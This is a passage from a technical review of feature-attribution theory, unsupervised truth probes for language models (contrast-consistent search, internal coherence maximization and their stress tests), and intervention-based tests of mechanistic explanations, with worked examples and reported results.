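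Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the gap in the second step. Symmetry forces two interchangeable features to move together only when they have the same baseline value and the same input value. For any other input, the path can bend. They constructed a rule that uses a straight line when symmetry applies and a curve when it does not, but called it artificial and saw no reason to prefer it. Others have since chosen different paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and includes an argument that the result preserves symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also replaces the straight line, and notes that path methods satisfy the other rules but may lose symmetry.

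*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed this gap by requiring that scores not depend on units. For example, changing a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, must leave the scores the same. If every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units can turn all the baseline values into 0 and all the input values into 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair of features, so the path has to be straight, and it stays straight when the units are changed back.

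That argument covers only single-path methods, so it excludes the Shapley value in advance. Their other results cover a wider range of methods and need different rules.

| Methods considered | Rules that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never turn back | Symmetry, independence from units |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, positivity, independence from units, proportionality |
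| All methods with a baseline, on smooth functions | Completeness, linearity, null-feature rule, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, on smooth functions | A fixed formula for products of powers, continuity |

Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, possibly in different models. If the output always responds at least as strongly to the first feature as to the second, the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as large as the second's.

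### Where the two methods disagree

For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the slopes at a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input are 2t² and t². Integrated gradients therefore gives (⅔, ⅓). The Shapley value gives (½, ½), because neither feature has any effect without the other. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of rules, and both sets include completeness, additivity, symmetry and the null-feature rule.

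This does not contradict Shapley's theorem. In his games a player is either present or absent, so the theorem covers only methods that use the model's output at the four corners, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The models x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ have the same outputs there. Integrated gradients also uses the points in between. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four rules when the features are continuous.

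They also describe how to get from one method to the other by splitting each feature's movement into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. For x₁²x₂, the second feature's score is then (2m + 1)/(6m), which is ½ with one step, 5/12 with two, and 0.35 with ten, and approaches ⅓ as m grows. The methods disagree because one changes each feature all at once and the other changes it gradually.

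Lundstrom and Razaviyayn favour integrated gradients for functions like x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where the first feature is multiplied in 100 times and the second once. They call an equal split "naive". Integrated gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the credit. The methods also differ in proportionality. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, the same ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. If x₁ and x₂ are sums of money paid into the same fund, the integrated gradients division seems fairer.

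The case for a gradual path is weaker when a feature cannot take intermediate values. A loan applicant either has a diploma or does not, and the model's response to half a diploma may be meaningless. In other cases, neither answer is clearly better. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally. They call the choice "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

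A tester can still call a tool wrong in the sense that it departs from its definition. A program that is supposed to calculate integrated gradients has a bug if it returns (½, ½) for x₁²x₂, and so does a Shapley program that returns (⅔, ⅓). A characterising set can prove that a tool matches its definition.

### Correct scores that do not answer the question

A tool can also be wrong in that it misleads its user. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. A doctor may want to know whether a watermark affects a model that reads X-rays. Both questions concern what the model does near one input, while completeness ties the scores to a baseline that may be far away.

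When a model has only one feature, completeness determines that feature's score. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Each of the four models below is made of one or two straight pieces.

| Model | Score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | Output rises |
| min(3x, 4 − x) | 2 | Output falls |
| min(2x, 2) | 2 | None |
| max(−x, x − 2) | 0 | Output rises |

Each score is the output at 2 minus the output at 0, so it is correct by definition. But a score of 2 can occur with a rise, a fall or no change, and a score of 0 does not mean that the feature has no effect. The ordinary gradient gives the right answer for all four models, but the rules exclude it because it violates completeness.

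*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

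The theorem needs two assumptions. First, some of the baseline inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

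Under these assumptions, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. The proof keeps a model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere until the model has the required score. Two models can therefore get the same score even if one rises near the input and the other falls. No rule for interpreting the scores, whatever threshold it uses, can guarantee better results than guessing.

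This guarantee concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they do. First, they proved that in a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the score and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases for suitable baselines. Second, they ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test inputs, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the model responded. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME were often much better on the tabular data, but no method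 did well on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing directly whether a feature matters near an input, by changing the feature at random many times and running the model on each version. If the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change, the user can calculate in advance how many runs are needed. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of more than 0.01 when a feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five runs detect such a change 92% of the time, with no false positives. For ten pixels that may act together, they estimate about 20,000 runs, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

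*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem is less surprising than it looks, because nobody should expect a list of scores to capture a highly non-linear model. This is only partly fair, since some of the models in the table above bend just once and so are not highly non-linear. The paper also proves that attribution fails for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no way forward, although they do advise querying the model. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead of single features, and proves a positive result for group scores. In x₁x₂, for example, giving the pair a score of 1 avoids having to divide that score between x₁ and x₂.

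Correlated features cause a further problem for users who want to learn about the world from a model. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The models 3x₁ and 3x₂ then make identical predictions, and training may produce either one by chance. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, their correct attributions are (3, 0) and (0, 3) respectively. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking in such a situcan be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and rank every pair of features. The proof also has a version for the proof checker Lean. If a bank retrained its lending model, income and savings could swap places in the ranking even though the bank's decisions stayed the same and both rankings were correct.

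## Truth probes built from consistency rules

People disagree about what rules attributions should satisfy, but few would dispute these rules for truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and "A and B" is true only if A and B both are. Both are metamorphic relations, and some researchers have trained probes to obey such rules, using no other information about truth. Such a probe satisfies its rules by design, so its value depends on how many wrong probes would also satisfy them.

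### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labelled answers. CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs a language model on both texts and records its activations at the end of each.

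Within each pair, one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would score the two texts as opposites, just as a truth probe should. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. This removes what the texts in each group have in common.

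The probe computes a weighted sum of the normalised activations and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be its score for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its score for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. The probe answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the answer is "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

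Over five language models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried beginning the prompt with a list of absurd answers to other questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS can find information that the model's output does not show. It is weaker evidence that CCS can detect truth despite false text in the prompt, because a list of correct answers affected the models in much the same way.

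### Constants and flipped labels

Burns and colleagues point out that each loss has a degenerate solution on its own. A probe can minimize the consistency loss by scoring every text 0.5, or the confidence loss by scoring every text 0. No constant score minimizes the sum of the two losses. The summed loss per question is 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5, 1 for a constant score of 0, and 0.2 for the best constant, 0.4, while a correct and fully confident probe has a loss of 0.

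The losses still do not determine which group of statements is true. Swapping 0 and 1 in every score of a correct, confident probe leaves the loss at zero. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy with and without the swap and reported the higher figure, which requires labelled answers.

They also describe a remedy that needs no labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "spiders are mammals" in different groups. One is then true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that contains the "and" statement is therefore the false group. A probe with every score flipped would give 0 to the cat statement, 1 to the spider statement, and 1 to the "and" statement, which breaks the rule that an "and" statement is true only if both parts are.

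The two statements have to come from different groups, because if both are true, the flipped probe gives 0 to each and to the "and" statement, which breaks no rule. The remedy also assumes that the model can compute whether compound statements are true. Burns and colleagues present the remedy only as possible in principle.

### Why any labelling passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS allows far more than one flipped solution. Their first theorem shows that, for any assignment of "Yes" or "No" to the questions, a probe that scores the assigned answer 1 and the other answer 0 has zero loss. The table gives an example with four questions and answers chosen by coin toss.

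| Question | Correct answer | Coin toss | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 7 an even number? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris the capital of France? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the Sun a planet? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This probe gets two of the four questions wrong. All 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four questions give a loss of zero, because the consistency loss compares only the two texts within a pair. It doesn't compare the answer about cats with the answer about Paris.

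A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers scores in between. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the change replaces each score, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 minus its value. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2, which mean "Yes", become 0.1 and 0.8, which mean "No". The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases.

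The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 here, because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a symmetrical version that rewards both, which stays at 0.01 after the change. They use the same version in their experiments.

The theorems show that wrong probes with the lowest possible loss exist. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the theorems do not show that training finds such a probe, or that a probe of the usual form can produce those scores. A CCS probe has one weight per activation and one constant term, so it cannot produce most labellings of a sufficiently large dataset. Which of the remaining labellings it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training method, and can only be determined by experiment.

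### What training finds

Farquhar and colleagues gave IMDb film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained probes to tell whether each review was positive. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had been accurate on the original prompts, but its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many of 50 runs from random starting points, the CCS probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe trained on labelled reviews still classified sentiment accurately, so the model's activations still contained that information.

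A probe that detected only "Banana" would violate consistency, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get equal scores. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation of how CCS can still learn the extra word. A model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether a text contains exactly one of the words "positive" and "Banana". This is true of only the "negative" text when the review is followed by "Banana", and of only the "positive" text when it is followed by "Shed". A probe that detects this combination therefore gives opposite scores to the two texts in every pair, and the extra word alone decides which text scores higher.

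In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added an opinion to each prompt, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The results were similar for T5-11B, a smaller model. A version of that model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that only detected whether the word in the opinion matched the word in the answer would give the same results.

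In a further experiment, the prompt contained no opinion about the text in question. It showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, sorting texts by topic and deliberately giving the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this on three other models, where CCS stayed accurate, so this result is less well established than the other two.

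These experiments suggest that CCS finds whichever feature varies most within the pairs. Laurito and colleagues explain why. Let X and Y be the values of some feature in the two normalised texts of a pair. The variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E means the average over all pairs. This is large when the values are large, which makes a probe confident, and when they have opposite signs, which makes it consistent. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction with the highest variance and uses no logical rules, yet in the experiments by Burns and colleagues it was right 70.1% of the time, close to the 71.2% for CCS. The success of CCS on ordinary datasets therefore says more about how prominent truth was in those datasets than about the power of the consistency rule.

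Laurito and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which is to group similar contrast pairs and normalise each group separately. If the groups correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between them. In the random-word test on the model Mistral-7B, CCS's accuracy rose from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81%. A probe trained on labels reached 94%. They say that their method does not distinguish what a model knows from what it represents someone else as knowing.

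### Whether more logic would help

The rule for "and" excludes the flipped probe, but no number of such rules would leave only the truth. Suppose n basic statements are logically independent, meaning that every combination of true and false is logically possible. A probe can give each one either label, then label every compound statement by the usual rules for "not", "and" and "or". The result never contradicts itself, because those rules fix the value of a compound from the values of its parts. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the basic statements, so 2ⁿ candidates remain, however many compounds a tester adds.

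Testing the rule for "and" excludes a probe that flips every score, but not one that flips only the scores of basic statements and combines them correctly. Such a probe scores "cats are mammals" as false and "spiders are mammals" as true. It then scores "cats are mammals and spiders are mammals" as false, which obeys the rule because it scored one of the two parts as false.

Logic rules out more labellings when the basic statements are related. Consider three people of different heights and the statements "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Cal" and "Ann is taller than Cal". Only six of the eight true/false labellings are consistent, one for each order of height. Somebody has to measure the people to choose between those six.

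Each known answer to one of n independent statements halves the number of candidates, so k known answers leave 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If logic is the only constraint, a characterising set would need all n answers.

In practice, a probe can find only features that the model represents, and these may be far fewer than 2ⁿ. Farquhar and colleagues disagree with the suggestion that there are few enough for a researcher to list them and pick the right one, because a model trained on internet text predicts it better if it represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so extra logical rules would not single out the model's own knowledge.

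If a model represented 1,000 complete sets of beliefs, ten questions with known answers could be enough to identify one of them, provided each question split the remaining candidates evenly. But no known-answer check can distinguish the model's own knowledge from a feature that records what well-informed people believe, because that feature gives the right answer to every question people can answer correctly. The two differ only where the model's knowledge is more accurate than people's, which is where a truth probe would be most useful.

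### Internal coherence maximization

A newer method adds a relation that connects independent statements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a language model labels a dataset itself and then trains on those labels. ICM looks for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. A model that has seen other claims labelled as correct or incorrect should be able to guess the label of the next one.

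The score for a set of labels is

U = α · (sum of log P(label | its statement and all the other labelled statements)) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, repairs any contradiction this causes, and checks the score. It keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it, with fewer of the latter as the search goes on, so that it does not get stuck early.

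Giving every statement the same label can score very well, because a model that has seen many statements marked "True" will predict "True" again. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 99% when all the labels are the same and 80% when they are correct. For 100 statements, the natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −1 for the constant labels and −22 for the correct ones.

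Wen and colleagues therefore add simple logical rules. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B cannot be better than A. The score's penalty for contradictions is too weak to enforce these rules alone. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, so in the example above the constant labels gain about 1,000 points, while 50 contradictory pairs, even counted twice, would subtract only 100. They also found that many contradictions remained when they relied on the score alone, so the search repairs contradictions directly.

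Read literally, the rule about different answers prevents the search from calling everything true, but not from calling everything false. The rule for comparisons in the worked example prevents both, because exactly one of "A is better" and "B is better" must be true. Without the rules, the search rarely gave every statement the same label on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but it almost always did on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

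The table compares ICM with training on labels from outside the model. Each CCS figure is the best result across all layers and both ways of assigning "true".

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

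ICM guessed an author's gender from a blog post with about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Starting the search with only wrong labels reduced accuracy moderately but did not make the method fail.

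To show the limits of the method, Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing would lead the model to connect a poem's quality with the sun, and the score does not depend on which concept the researcher has in mind. ICM should therefore find the truth only when truth is the concept that the task most readily brings out in the model.

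### Stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are. In those datasets, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false statements are about equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties and ran several methods on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute, in place of ICM. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

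The first tests used pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, with a distracting feature added to one of the two at random. Adding a professor's agreement with one solution to the prompt lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a different verb tense by less than 2. Another test used political statements with a prompt about whether each was factually correct, but almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

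Unequal numbers of true and false statements cause a different problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, the texts that call the claim true are all true, and normalisation removes truth along with the word "true". As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on such a set than on a balanced one. By the same argument, they should also fail when every claim is wrong, but they did as well on such a set as on balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising.

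The imbalance matters because people want to use these methods to find rare dangers. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell harmless sequences of computer commands from ones that install malware, after training on data that was 99% or 100% harmless. They measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Only one method exceeded 75%, a probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one.

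The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and the solutions scores near the extremes. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths solutions, which is 50% if a method treats the two kinds of statement alike. No method without access to labels for this task got above 60%, although some were good at ranking right solutions above wrong ones.

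They tried two remedies. One combines the votes of up to 256 probes, in the hope that some of them track the truth. The other trains a probe on both the CCS losses and labelled easy questions, which adds known-answer checks to the consistency rules. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Only combined PCA probes avoided the failure on political statements. Normalising by group, the remedy from Laurito and colleagues, made little difference when the distraction was a professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check against.

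### The case for coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why methods like ICM often find the right labelling when so many are consistent. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a language model. This joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

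In their example, a model gives a 30% probability that someone has mayonnaise with both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four combinations of other sauces. Mayonnaise is not the most likely sauce for either food alone, because it has a probability of 30%, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have 35%. But mayonnaise with both is the most likely pair of answers, and so the most coherent. Similarly, a model that is unsure about each of many statements may still assign a higher probability to one set of answers as a whole.

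Coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits needed to write the answers down using the model's predictions. Statisticians have long used short descriptions to guard against overfitting, and Qiu and colleagues apply this to answers. Suppose somebody knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions, and a full set of answers has a description of L bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on the N questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

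√[(2L + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With L = 100 and δ = 5%, the possible difference is 32 percentage points for 1,000 known answers and 10 points for 10,000. More coherent answers have a smaller L, so their guarantee is stronger. The main theorem concerns a method that maximises accuracy on the known answers minus a penalty for length. A lower bound on the method's worst-case accuracy is highest when the model used to measure length is closest to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available.

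They acknowledge that the theorem concerns maximising a lower bound, which may be far from the accuracy a method achieves, and that they did not compare coherence with other penalties in experiments. The guarantee also needs known answers, which ICM does not use. They respond that the pretrained model already contains this information from its training data, but their claim that maximising coherence alone amounts to the same thing is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. A pretrained model also learns to predict what people write, including common misconceptions, so the most probable set of answers may not be the true one.

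Qiu and colleagues address the objection that coherence could also lead to a conspiracy theory. They reply that most false systems of belief are less coherent than the truth because they conflict with the training data somewhere. They leave open whether the training data is enough to determine a single answer. Using it still improves on logic alone, which allows 2ⁿ labellings, because a pretrained model does not treat them all as equally probable.

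In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems based on its other answers. In the best configuration, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy within each run peaked at an average of 46%, usually about halfway through, which means many runs got worse afterwards. The researchers recommend stopping early, but finding the right moment requires some way of measuring accuracy, such as a set of questions with known answers.

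## Mechanistic explanations that pass intervention tests

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. A mechanistic explanation is the stronger claim that the network follows a particular algorithm and that particular parts of the network hold the algorithm's intermediate results. To test such a claim, researchers change the activations in one of those parts and check whether the network's output changes the way the algorithm's would.

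### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. L records whether the left pair matches, and R records whether the right pair does. The algorithm answers "yes" when L and R are equal.

An interchange intervention gives one variable the value it has for a different input. The table shows the effect on the algorithm when the input is AABC but L takes its value from DEFF.

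| | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABC | true | false | no |
| DEFF | false | true | no |
| AABC, with L from DEFF | false | false | yes |

To do the same in the network, a tester who believes that certain neurons hold L runs the network on DEFF and records those neurons' activations. The tester then runs it on AABC with the neurons fixed at the recorded values. If the explanation is right, the network now outputs "yes", although it outputs "no" for both inputs without the intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing gives 50%.

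If the answers match under every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This requirement resembles equivariance, because changing the network and then reading off the algorithm's variables must give the same result as reading off the variables and then changing the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines interpretations this way, and notes that any circuit (a part of a network that performs some task) is trivially an interpretation of itself.

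A network may spread L over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Testers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. In the simplest maps, each coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons. Testers assign some coordinates to L and some to R, swap the ones for L, convert the coordinates back into activations, and run the rest of the network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a common method for learning the map, called distributed alignment search, in which the network stays frozen while training adjusts the map until the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs. The map is therefore trained to pass the test, like the consistency-trained probes in the previous section.

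### How a map can do the algorithm's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions and with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The test therefore excludes almost nothing when the map is unrestricted. The theorem covers interventions that use values from real inputs, the kind researchers usually test.

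The letter task shows how the proof works. Each possible input gets a number, say 17 for AABC and 42 for DEFF. The layer has three coordinates, one for L, one for R and one spare. The map turns the activations for input 17 into (17, 17, 17) and those for input 42 into (42, 42, 42), so each coordinate alone identifies the input. Replacing input 17's L coordinate with input 42's then gives (42, 17, 17).

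No single input produces the combination of L from input 42 and R from input 17, so the map's designer can map it back to any unused activations. The designer works out both values, finds that the algorithm outputs "yes" for them, and chooses activations for which the network also outputs "yes". Repeating this for every combination gives a perfect score even if the network never computes L or R, because the map computes and compares them.

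Each of the five assumptions has a role in this construction.

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered | Leaves enough unused activations |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Lets the map identify the input |
| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Lets the map choose the answer |
| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in order, with a spare neuron in each layer | Gives each variable its own coordinate |
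| The network solves the task | Makes the answer right when nothing is swapped |

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. Texts can be numbered, for example. They also prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second assumption if we ignore rounding.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether training does, Sutter and colleagues used a small network that had learned a version of the pairs task, with lists of numbers instead of letters, to over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm with L and R fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network stores the two variables. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80%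 on networks with random weights. Those networks cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them, and the map must have supplied much of the ability that a researcher would attribute to the network.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to follow known algorithms. One computed "A and B, or B and C", and the other computed the equivalent "B, and either A or C", which has different intermediate steps. At the layer where they had trained these steps, linear maps gave the right algorithm a score of about 100%, and the wrong one about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With more powerful, non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared, so the test was much less useful for distinguishing right explanations from wrong ones.

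### Untrained networks and new names

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models. Their prompts name two people and stop just before the recipient's name, as in "Ann and Bob found a map. Bob gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. But non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained copies of all four.

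As with heat maps, a result that an untrained network can match is not evidence for the explanation. Linear maps did better by this standard. On the largest model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so even a linear map may contribute some of the answer.

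Those tests used new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model on entirely new names, they could no longer align the untrained copy with the algorithm, even with a complex map. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained copy had probably memorised how to handle particular names. This was one task at one layer, but it shows that new inputs can expose an explanation that depends on memorisation if they leave out whatever was memorised.

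Memorisation also explains a result from the pairs task. One algorithm copies the first of the four items into its intermediate variable and does all the remaining work in one step. With 1.28 million training examples, no non-linear map scored above 55% for this algorithm, even on the training data, but with 1,000 examples, a non-linear map scored over 99% on the training data.

A failed search does not prove an explanation wrong either. Sutter and colleagues repeated the names experiment on five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random starting point. They found no good non-linear map for one version that had learned the task. They suspect the map needed better training, because another search made no progress for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly succeeded.

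### Linear maps can also pass wrongly

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the look-up table in the proof, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that it still allows some wrong explanations. Their example is a false rule of English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". They imagine giving an ordinary language model an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron cannot affect the output, so the model still produces "the woman is".

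A linear map can nevertheless connect that neuron to the verb. Let g be the neuron's activation, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the model's own signal for grammatical number. The model produces a plural verb when n is above 0. Suppose n is −0.5 for both words, which are singular. The map replaces g and n with their sum s = n + g and their difference d = n − g. For "man", s = −1.5 and d = 0.5, and for "woman", s = 0.5 and d = −1.5.

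Inserting s from "woman" into the run on "man" makes both s and d equal to 0.5. Converting back gives n = (s + d)/2 = 0.5, so the model produces a plural verb. Inserting s from "man" into the run on "woman" gives n = −1.5, so the verb is singular. Both results match the invented rule. Gender seems to control the verb only because the map mixed a signal the model doesn't use with one it does.

Real models don't need the extra neuron as long as one direction in the activations separates the inputs into two groups and another changes the output. Sutter and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that a linear map can then link the two directions, provided the groups are tight and well separated relative to the distance from the point where the output changes. They prove a similar result under stricter conditions for rotations, the usual choice in distributed alignment search. In their experiments,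 rotating the activations and then applying a general linear function to just two of the coordinates was enough to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1B.

Unlike that rule for an English model, the explanation tested in the second experiment was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and other researchers had suggested that it keeps track of whether to carry a one. If so, an interchange intervention that replaces the carry in 27 + 64 with the absence of a carry in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not reliably produced such changes, but the slightly more flexible map did.

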